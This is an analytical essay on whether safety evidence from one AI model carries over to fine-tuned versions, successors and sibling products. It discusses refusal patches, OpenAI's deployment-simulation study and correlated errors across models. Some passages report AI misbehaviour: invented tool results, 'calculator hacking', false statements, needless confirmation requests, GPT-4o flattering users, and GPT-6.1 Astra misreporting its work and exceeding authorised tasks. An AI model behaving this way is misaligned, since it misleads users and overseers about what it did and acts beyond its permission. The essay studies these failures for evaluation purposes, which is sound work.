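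Han and Takahashi built a patch that strengthens the direction associated with refusing. A company can extract the patch once from an original model and apply it to any model derived from that original. On an average of four measures (safety, resistance to misuse in cyberattacks, answering harmless requests and general knowledge), their preferred version recovered about 55% of the loss in the Llama group and 36% in the Qwen group, though three of the Llama models got worse. On models with 27 billion weights, the patch raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 7.6.

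Developers might do better to make the original model's safety harder to disturb through fine-tuning. Shang and colleagues started with a small model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining data, for instance by rewriting unsafe web pages. They then had an ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights write replies, and trained it by using the first model's predictions to correct them word by word. When they fine-tuned this second model on school mathematics, its rate of harmful replies rose by 5.0 percentage points, less than half the 11.6-point rise in a similar model that had received only the usual safety training. The foundation model's developer would probably have to do this work, because most companies that build on a model can't repeat its safety training.

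Even if a repair returned every score to its original level, the original model's deployment record would not carry over to the repaired model, which has different weights from both the original and the fine-tuned one. The safety scores after *SafeGene* and the refusal patch were sometimes better than the original's, so these methods don't simply undo what fine-tuning did. They target refusals and were tested mainly on refusals. They weren't designed to restore, for example, the original model's accuracy about doses for small children.

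The old deployment record was valuable because it covered failures no tester had thought of. A repair targets the failures its designers chose to measure, and the company can confirm only that those are gone.

### What the old evaluation still supports

An evaluation of the original model remains valid for that model, which a company may be able to keep using for some purposes. If the pharmacy trains a LoRA add-on, it can switch the add-on off and get exactly the old weights back. It could use the add-on for questions about medicines and the original model for questions about opening hours and deliveries. The retailer's record would still be relevant to the questions about opening hours and deliveries, provided that the instructions, tools and filters were similar. The pharmacy would have to test the software that sorts the questions, because a dose question sent to the original model could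 get a poor answer.

The old evaluation also gives the company specific things to check, such as pairs of medicines that the original model confused. A correct answer from the original model is a reason to expect a correct answer from the fine-tuned model, but the fine-tuning experiments give no general figure for how strong that reason is.

A company can get more from the old record by comparing the two models directly. Suppose that it gives both the same questions and looks for answers that differ in a way that matters. The fine-tuned model can fail only where the original fails too or where the answers differ, so

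pB ≤ pA + chance that the answers differ in a way that matters

Here pA is the original model's failure probability and pB is the fine-tuned model's, both for the new product's mix of questions. If the company compares the two models' answers to n randomly chosen questions and finds no important difference, then with 95% confidence the chance of an important difference on any such question is at most about 3/n.

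For the pharmacy's conversations about subjects other than medicines, the retailer's record limits pA to about 3 in a million. If the company compared 10,000 of these conversations and found no important difference, it could limit pB to about 3 in 10,000. This limit is a hundred times weaker than the original model's, and almost all of it comes from the comparison. The company would get practically the same limit if people checked the fine-tuned model's 10,000 answers directly and found no failures. Comparing may take less work, because people need to look closely only at the answers that have changed.

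Comparing the new answers with the old ones is less useful for questions about doses. The company fine-tuned the model to change those answers, so many should differ, and a pharmacist would have to decide whether each new answer was right.

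## Does one model's record predict how its successor will behave?

A company that fine-tunes a model can keep the original and compare it with the fine-tuned version. It has less control over a successor, because the supplier decides when to introduce the new model and when to retire the old one. The old model's record helps predict the successor's behavior only if the developer's models tend to fail in similar ways.

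A model's record may not predict how its successor will behave. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the second drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. A person reading the code would hardly have noticed these marks, but they would have broken a product that ran the code directly.

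Those comparisons used small sets of test questions. OpenAI has since measured successive models on real conversations, which are much closer to the evidence a company would want to carry over.

### Reusing the failure rates or only the conversations

The logs of an old product show how often the old model failed and what people asked it. A company can use the failure rates to make a previous-rate forecast, which assumes that the successor will fail exactly as often as its predecessor did. Alternatively, it can use deployment simulation, which ignores the old rates and gives the old users' conversations to the new model to see how often it fails on them.

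Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the two. They work at OpenAI and used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason in writing before they answer. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing the result of a web search. The procedure has five steps:

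1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, with software and tools as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader, count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
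5. If the company releases the model, run the same grader on real conversations with it and compare the result with the forecast.

If A is the old model and B is the new one, the two forecasts are

previous-rate forecast: B's rate in use ≈ A's rate in use

deployment simulation: B's rate in use ≈ B's rate when replying to A's users

Only the first treats the old model's good behaviour as evidence about the new model. The second is a new test that uses questions from the old record. If the retailer replays old conversations with a successor and finds no harmful reply, the number of replies it checked determines what it can claim, not its million clean conversations with the old model. Those conversations are still valuable because they supply realistic questions in the right proportions, and a company rarely knows what its users will ask.

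Old conversations also have an advantage over questions that testers write, because a model is less likely to recognise them as a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of records from each group of conventional tests.

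### Which forecast was closer?

The main comparison used GPT-5.2's conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour. The table gives some of the results from Williams and colleagues, in cases per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 column is also the previous-rate forecast.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4 in use | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
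| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | Simulation |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Previous rate |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Previous rate |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Previous rate |

Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Williams and colleagues had planned to test whether it was better on average, using a score that penalises forecasts more for giving the observed count a lower probability. Simulation scored slightly worse on average. If neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur about two times in three (p = 0.66).

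For GPT-5.4, simulation and the previous model's rate were similarly accurate, each with a median error of about 1.5-fold against the published rates. Simulation missed by more than a factor of two in five categories, compared with seven for the previous model's rate, but it also made by far the worst error. That error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. A developer relying on that forecast would have thought the problem had nearly disappeared when it had tripled.

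Simulation did better where behaviour changed more. In the 11 categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, it had the lower error in eight. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, compares the two forecasts only on this group and argues that large changes matter most for a release decision. They probably do, but this comparison favours simulation, because the previous-rate forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5 times in all 11 categories. The other nine favour the previous-rate forecast, because its error there is by definition smaller than that, and simulation was closer in only three of them.

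Before release, a developer also doesn't know which rates will change, only where the simulation's forecast differs from the previous rate. The two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in four of these, and the previous rate was closer in the other four. One release is too little evidence to settle the matter, but these results give a developer no reason to trust the simulation over the previous rate whenever the two conflict.

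Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between simulated and real rates across three releases. This is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the order roughly right will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 when the forecast comes from simulation and 0.87 when it is simply the previous model's rate.

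The team handled the test well. It registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. It then found that it had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7. Before the correction, simulation was ahead in 12 categories, with a p-value of 0.20.

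### A clearer gain over conventional tests

OpenAI's usual tests include a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether each kind of prohibited content would become more or less common. Across three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so for seven. The simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, which rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies instead of falling as forecast.

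Three of the six mistakes on the difficult prompts concerned extremism. All four models passed every one of those prompts, so the failure rate on the test stayed at zero, while the rate in real use went from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6. A perfect score on the old test was uninformative because the test was too easy for all the models, or perhaps because it contained the wrong questions.

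The team developed its method after two of the three releases, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The comparison is still useful to a company, which could easily make the same mistake by testing each new model only on its product's past failures.

The same figures give a rough idea of how often a successor is no worse than its predecessor. Over the three releases and nine kinds of prohibited content, the real rate fell in 13 of 27 cases. By the track-record rule, that supports only about 48% confidence that a successor will be no worse on any one kind of content. Some of the changes were tiny and the cases are not independent, but OpenAI's newer models clearly did not improve on every kind of content.

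### Why the same model behaved differently in the simulation

A simulation can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own later deployment. The forecast's error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast ÷ real rate = (replayed rate on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ replayed rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replayed rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ real rate)

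The first ratio measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of the replay environment. They can offset each other, for example if one is 2 and the other is one half.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The replay environment must therefore have distorted the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of at least eight, even though the weights and conversations were the same. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened because they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a difference they have since removed. OpenAI expects this kind of error to be easier to fix than errors caused by changes in what users ask. That may be true for OpenAI, which runs the real service, but a company that rents a model from a host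 can't inspect most of the software that produces the answers.

Changes in users' conversations mattered less, but that result depends on who was using the models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both served ChatGPT's general users, a few months apart. The pharmacy's questions would differ from the retailer's much more than ChatGPT conversations differ from one season to the next. If the pharmacy company replayed the retailer's logs with a successor model, it would still have only 100 conversations about doses.

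Tools make a faithful replay harder. When a model edits files or sends requests over a network, the results depend on the current state of other systems, and letting an untested model act on live systems is risky. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools. For about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, they gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to some services. A third model then compared real and simulated records in pairs and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources. The team used this method to forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour inside OpenAI but reports no later measurements to test the forecast.

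### An old model has no single failure rate

The previous-rate forecast also assumes that the old model had a single rate. Williams and colleagues tracked the rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from week to week while each was in use. In the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. It varied more between models only in the categories with the largest variation.

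A company could therefore get quite different forecasts from the same old model by choosing different weeks. The drift may not have come from the model, since OpenAI was editing ChatGPT's instructions and making other adjustments during these periods, and users may have changed what they asked. Chance probably contributed too. If the 200,000 conversations sampled from GPT-5 were spread evenly over its three months, each week had about 15,000, and a misbehaviour with a rate of 5 in 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average.

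Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period and later concluded that using only the most recent ones might have worked better. That seems sensible for products whose users keep changing. But a shorter period means fewer conversations, so the company would measure rare failures less precisely, and these are already the hardest to measure.

### Failures with no past rate

The old conversations are most useful when the successor fails in a way its predecessor never did. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. GPT-5's record could not have contained a useful rate for it because nobody had thought to track it. But when Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to replay GPT-5's conversations, their automated search found the behaviour. This did not require any earlier reply in those conversations to show it.

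They ran this search when they already knew about calculator hacking, which was fairly common. They call the result limited evidence that the search works. They also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations and found none. They assume that the search catches any kind that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. If so, it would very probably have found any new kind that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

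OpenAI says the rarest failures these experiments can detect occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that rare has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 200,000 replayed conversations, and Williams and colleagues note that a 1 in 10 million failure would probably be missing from a simulation of a million. They suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling. This could help with rare failures if someone can guess what triggers them.

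The simulation also produces only one reply per conversation. The old model wrote the earlier replies, so the new one always takes over partway through an exchange that it might have conducted differently. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns. But simulating one reply could still miss a failure that builds up over a long conversation as the user responds to the new model's tone.

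### Accurate forecasts of what the grader counts

GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies in both the simulation and the check after release. Using the same grader makes the comparison fair, but a mistake the grader makes in both stages doesn't show up as a forecasting error. If it catches only half of the harmful replies each time, the forecast can match the measured rate while the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier reports, but Williams and colleagues accept that they may be imperfect. For the dishonest behaviours, the grader also has to read the model's written reasoning, which might not reveal a future model's intentions.

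None of the 20 categories covers an ordinary mistake. "Fabricated facts" covers only cases where the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. If a successor gave the wrong dose for a child by mistake, the reply would probably not count as misbehaviour. To catch such errors, the pharmacy company would have to write its own grading instructions and have pharmacists check them.

The conversations also leave out most business uses. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, and all traffic from the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. They also excluded conversations with attached files, temporary chats and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The results therefore describe one consumer product from OpenAI, which also made the models, studied the failures and published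 the findings. They contain no direct evidence about a shopping or pharmacy assistant built by another firm.

A firm with its own logs could repeat the procedure. If the retailer's supplier introduced a successor, the retailer could replay its customers' conversations, if it had permission to use them, through the new model with its own instructions and filters. The forecast would then be for its own product and customers.

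### Replaying public conversations

A new developer has no logs of its own to replay, but it could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models and compared the results with real ChatGPT use.

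Forecasts from the WildChat replay were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent logs. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but a company choosing between two models would want stronger evidence.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Ninety-five per cent of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a very common failure from a very rare one, but not a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 900. WildChat messages revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although users wrote them years before that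 model existed.

The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to tool use and long tasks, such as inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work. WildChat has few conversations involving tools or long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A company building an assistant that orders medicines or updates records would most need to predict these tool-use and long-task failures, and WildChat would be least useful for that.

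It isn't clear how well the method would work for other developers' models either. WildChat's conversations came from people using OpenAI's models, and Sheahan and Carroll could check the forecasts only against OpenAI's private logs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company had already updated the model several times, so it had a long record of the model's use and experience with such updates.

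OpenAI published an explanation in early May. The new version had done well on the standard tests, and the small share of users who received it in a trial had seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the test results and the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision.

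Part of the problem came from the deployment evidence. OpenAI had added a training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the one that had been limiting flattery. People often enjoy agreement, so a flattering answer could earn a good rating and make the record look better. A company would make the same mistake if it counted satisfied users as evidence of reliability.

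The previous rate of flattery would have been a poor forecast because the update changed it sharply, and OpenAI wasn't measuring it anyway. Replaying old conversations through the updated model would have shown a reviewer flattering replies before release. The reviewer might not have objected, though, since each reply might have seemed merely friendly by itself.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its neighbours

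In a more recent case, by contrast, OpenAI found the problem before release. In September 2026 it began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, a new flagship model. OpenAI reported that Astra handled difficult and adversarial requests more safely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A later revision of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

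Tests of the next model in the line, GPT-6.1 Astra, soon supported that caution. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them first.

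The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better at completing complex tasks and less inclined to stop before finishing. The same persistence may have made it exceed the limits users had set. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the right balance was difficult to find. A company that looked only at the share of tasks completed would have expected the successor to be the better product.

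According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI intends to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to correct the deceptive behaviour through further training once it has found the cause. If the cause lies in the later stages of training, then successive models can differ in whether they report their work honestly even when they share their pretraining. The press accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was or whether replaying GPT-6 Astra's conversations would have predicted it.

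The next release was closer to its predecessor's record, but not on every measure. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which describes GPT-6.2 Astra as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind. However, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and OpenAI adjusted its refusals after finding that it had become easier to talk into answering dangerous requests. A pharmacy that used the model to order medicines might therefore not learn that an order had failed.

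## Do products built on the same model fail together?

The pharmacy company is one of many customers using the same model. A failure in another customer's product is usually stronger evidence about the pharmacy's product than a clean record is, but how much stronger depends on how much relevant use the record covers.

### One failure and a hundred successes

Suppose the pharmacy thinks there is an even chance that the model has a particular defect, which causes a harmful answer to one dose question in 200. The retailer has had 100 conversations about doses. If the model has the defect, the chance that at least one of them went wrong is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. If all 100 went well, Bayes' theorem gives

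chance of the defect = (0.5 × 0.61) / (0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5) ≈ 38%

A single failure caused by the defect would have raised the pharmacy's figure from 50% to 100%, while 100 successes lower it only to 38%. If the retailer records only one in ten failures, the 100 successes lower the figure only to 49%, but a recorded failure caused by the defect would still raise it to 100%.

The difference shrinks as relevant use accumulates. After 1,000 clean, fully checked conversations about doses, the chance of this defect would be below 1%. But a clean record is evidence only against defects that the earlier use would have triggered.

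A failure in the retailer's product may come from its instructions, filters or host rather than the model. The pharmacy can check whether its own product is affected by asking it the same question several times. If the product gives the harmful answer, the pharmacy has the problem too, whatever the cause.

### A defect in a shared text encoder

In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) looked for defects in a shared component and then checked whether they appeared in the products that used it. The component was the text encoder of the CLIP model, which many image generators used to turn a user's sentence into a list of numbers from which they drew the picture. If two sentences with different meanings produce nearly the same numbers, at least one of the pictures will probably be wrong.

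The researchers' program searched collections of captions for such pairs, for example "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". A language model then described the patterns it saw in the pairs and wrote new pairs to match. The researchers found 14 kinds of failure this way, including ignored negation and confused positions, without running any image generator.

Tong and colleagues then gave 100 of the new pairs to four image products, choosing a product at random for each pair. Two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced the pair. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of the pairs, compared with about 20% for pairs from a version of the program that skipped the CLIP comparison. The same kinds of sentence caused errors in video. One video product showed a turning turbine for the prompt "a wind turbine at rest".

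The program chose sentences that CLIP confuses, so the 80% is not a failure rate for ordinary use. The result does show that testing a shared part can reveal failures in products with hardly any record of their own, since two of the products had come out within two weeks of the paper's writing.

But sharing CLIP can't be the whole explanation. The researchers later tried 27 inputs from the paper's first version on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3, which use other encoders. About 70% of the inputs caused failures in each model. This figure is hard to interpret because the inputs had already caused failures elsewhere and there was no comparison group. Still, it suggests that separately trained models can share some weaknesses.

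A defect in a shared component can also remain in products after it is discovered. Tong and colleagues point out that fixing CLIP would not fix the products built on it, because most of them would need retraining to work with the corrected model's outputs.

### Which defects survive further training?

Companies often train a shared model further, and two papers from 2022 seem to disagree about whether its defects survive this.

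Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, pretrained models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, after adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs. They then trained the models for other tasks, using images without the square. Adding the square to test images still made the models misclassify images they had otherwise got right. The effect was weaker when this later training could change every weight instead of only the last layer.

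Ordinary defects also survived further training. Models trained on ImageNet associate a round yellow shape with tennis balls, and the shape still influenced their answers after further training on a second set of images with no tennis-ball category. Models trained only on the second set did not have this problem.

A simple linear classifier shows how this can happen. It has weights w and predicts a probability σ(w·x) for an input x whose correct label y is 0 or 1. One training step with step size η gives

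new w = w − η(σ(w·x) − y)x

Suppose a feature v is absent from the new training data, meaning that x·v = 0 for every example x. Then training does not change w·v, the classifier's sensitivity to v, however long it lasts. This is only a partial guide to how language models will behave, because they are not linear and fine-tuning can change their behaviour on topics far from the fine-tuning data.

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) found much less inheritance. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect abusive comments. Before fine-tuning, they altered the pretrained model, for instance by reducing its associations between gender and occupation or adding random noise to its weights. These changes hardly affected the bias after fine-tuning. However strongly they corrected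 the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model was still about 1.3 times as likely to correctly identify a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she".

Steed and colleagues found that bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias afterwards, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across the groups mentioned in the comments. But most of this relationship disappeared once they accounted for bias in the fine-tuning data, which contained many of the same stereotypes as the pretraining data.

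The two papers' results may differ because of what the new training data contained. The biographies included many examples of the occupations in question, so fine-tuning could replace what the model had learned about them. The images Salman and colleagues used for further training contained no yellow squares. When they added squares at random to the new data, the defect disappeared, as long as training could change every weight.

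One result from the comments experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers deleted every mention of certain groups from the training comments, the pretrained model kept its bias against those words, while a model without pretraining did not. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) also found that image models can inherit biases, and that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can often correct them. If language models behave similarly, training on pharmacists' answers is more likely to remove an inherited mistake about doses than one about a subject the pharmacists never mention.

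These experiments used old classifiers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied models that generate text. They measured 32 biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to the same treatment with "10% mortality". They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination.

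The resulting models resembled others with the same pretraining more than others with the same instruction data, but the groups overlapped heavily. On a scale from 0 (no separation between groups) to 1 (complete separation), grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

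Work from 2026 suggests that products built on the same model are more likely to share some defects than others. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that, in one model with 7 billion weights, biases that persisted when the question was reworded were more likely to come from pretraining, while those that depended on the wording more often came from fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that pretrained models almost never follow misleading cues, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, but the same models often do after alignment training.

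Most companies build on a model that has already had its developer's alignment training, so their products inherit defects from both pretraining and alignment training. The products may also share other components without the companies noticing. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that differences in bias between versions of CLIP did not consistently carry over to products that combined CLIP with a language model. The paper attributes this to the products using the same kind of frozen language model, which made their biases similar.

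### Different models with the same wrong answers

The pharmacy might hope to escape a shared defect by changing supplier. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often different models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models they calculated

agreement when both are wrong = questions with the same wrong answer ÷ questions both got wrong

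Questions that either model answered correctly don't count, because otherwise any two accurate models would look alike.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement | 60% | 42% |
| Increase if the developer is the same | 2 points | 7 points |
| Increase if the architecture is the same | Not measured | 8 points |

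The estimates in the last two rows hold the models' accuracy and some other characteristics constant. A shared developer or architecture increased agreement, but most of the agreement was present even when models shared neither. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A company that replaces one leading model with another may therefore encounter some of the same failures.

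The comparison with random answers exaggerates the problem somewhat, because two models may choose the same plausible wrong option for unrelated reasons. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, based on how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question.

Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A company that treated these models' records as independent evidence might have been counting the same evidence twice.

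The pharmacy would benefit from knowing how much more alike two answers are when they come from the same model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on numerical estimation questions. On three of its four data sets, the errors in two answers had a correlation of about 0.9 when the answers came from the same model and about 0.6 when they came from different models. On the fourth, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.37. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than other models, which conflicts with the developer effect that Kim and colleagues found. But that effect was small, and the newer experiment used small models and a different kind of question.

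Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the chance that every model fails on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found that all 15 were wrong on 16 of them, or 3.3%. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations gave 0.11%, one-thirtieth of the observed rate. The gap remained with only one model from each provider. Errors in the answer key could account for some of the 16 questions, since correct answers would have been marked wrong.

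Taking a vote among several models may not prevent shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but voting did not always select it.

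These experiments mostly used exam questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about how often two pharmacy assistants would give the same customer the same harmful advice.

### Failing the same person twice

Products that fail together can harm people in a way that no single product's record reveals. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, had shown mathematically that if many employers or lenders adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked instead at the people affected, and measured

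homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

If two products each fail 5% of people independently, they should both fail 0.25%. If they actually both fail 1%, the ratio is 4.

In experiments with German credit records and US census data, training systems on the same examples generally raised this ratio. Each system's own failure rate barely changed, so a company that examined each system separately would have missed the increase.

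Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. For photographs, separately trained systems had a higher ratio than systems built on CLIP, contrary to what the researchers expected. For text, where they could compare only groups of people, the ratio was highest when developers froze the shared model and trained only a final layer. A method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged had about the same ratio as fine-tuning all of them. The number of weights that two products share therefore does not reliably predict how many failures they share.

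Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if each employer had chosen at random. If all 20 had used the same model's ranking, 75% would have got no interview. Not all of these rejections would be mistakes, since some applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job.

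A customer who doubts a pharmacy assistant's answer about a dose might check it with a retailer's assistant. If both assistants use the same model and make the same mistake, she will be more confident in the wrong dose than if she had asked only once.

### Pooling the records of several products

Suppose that ten companies have each had 100,000 clean conversations with products built on the pharmacy's model. The pharmacy would like to count all million as evidence. But conversations within one product share its instructions, filters and kind of customer, so their outcomes are not independent. Statisticians can correct for this with

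effective number of conversations = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

n is the total number of conversations, m is the number per product, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations in the same product. The formula works because each conversation is correlated with the m − 1 others in its product, which makes the variance of the average failure rate 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if conversations were independent. Every conversation counts fully when r is 0, while all the conversations in a product together count as one when r is 1.

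Suppose r is 0.01. The million conversations then provide as much evidence as 1,000,000 / (1 + 99,999 × 0.01), or about 1,000, independent ones. This assumes that failure records are complete, that the products are used equally, that any two conversations within a product are equally correlated, that different products are otherwise independent, and that the new product is a typical member of the same group. The value of r is invented because none of the research described here measures it for products built on one language model.

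Even the figure of 1,000 is generous to the pharmacy. It describes how precisely the records measure the average failure rate of products like these ten, but an eleventh product may be better or worse than average. Allowing for that difference gives

effective number for the eleventh product = 1 / (1/1,000 + 0.01) ≈ 90

However many products the pharmacy added, this number could never exceed 1/r, or 100.

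For rare failures, even a correlation of 0.01 can mean that products differ greatly. For example, the correlation would be about 0.01 if one product in 100 failed in 1% of its conversations and the other 99 never failed. A bad product would almost certainly fail at least once in 100,000 conversations, so ten clean records of that length would show that those ten products are good. But because ten is a small sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad products would still be 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, by the same calculation as for a clean record.

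If r were only 0.0001, the million conversations would provide as much evidence as about 91,000 independent ones for the average product and 9,000 for the eleventh. The pharmacy can't tell from ten clean records which value of r is right, because r describes how failures cluster and those records contain none. It would need records from products that did fail.

With r at 0.01, more use of the same products would add almost nothing. Ten products with only 1,000 conversations each would already be worth about 910 independent conversations for estimating the average. A hundred products with 10,000 each would be worth about 9,900, with the same total of one million conversations. Zhao and colleagues similarly concluded that, for safety systems, observing more systems eventually became more informative than having longer records.

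If the pharmacy used a different model, even the figure of 90 would be too high. All ten products might have done well because of some strength in the model they share, so they would be closer to one example than to ten.

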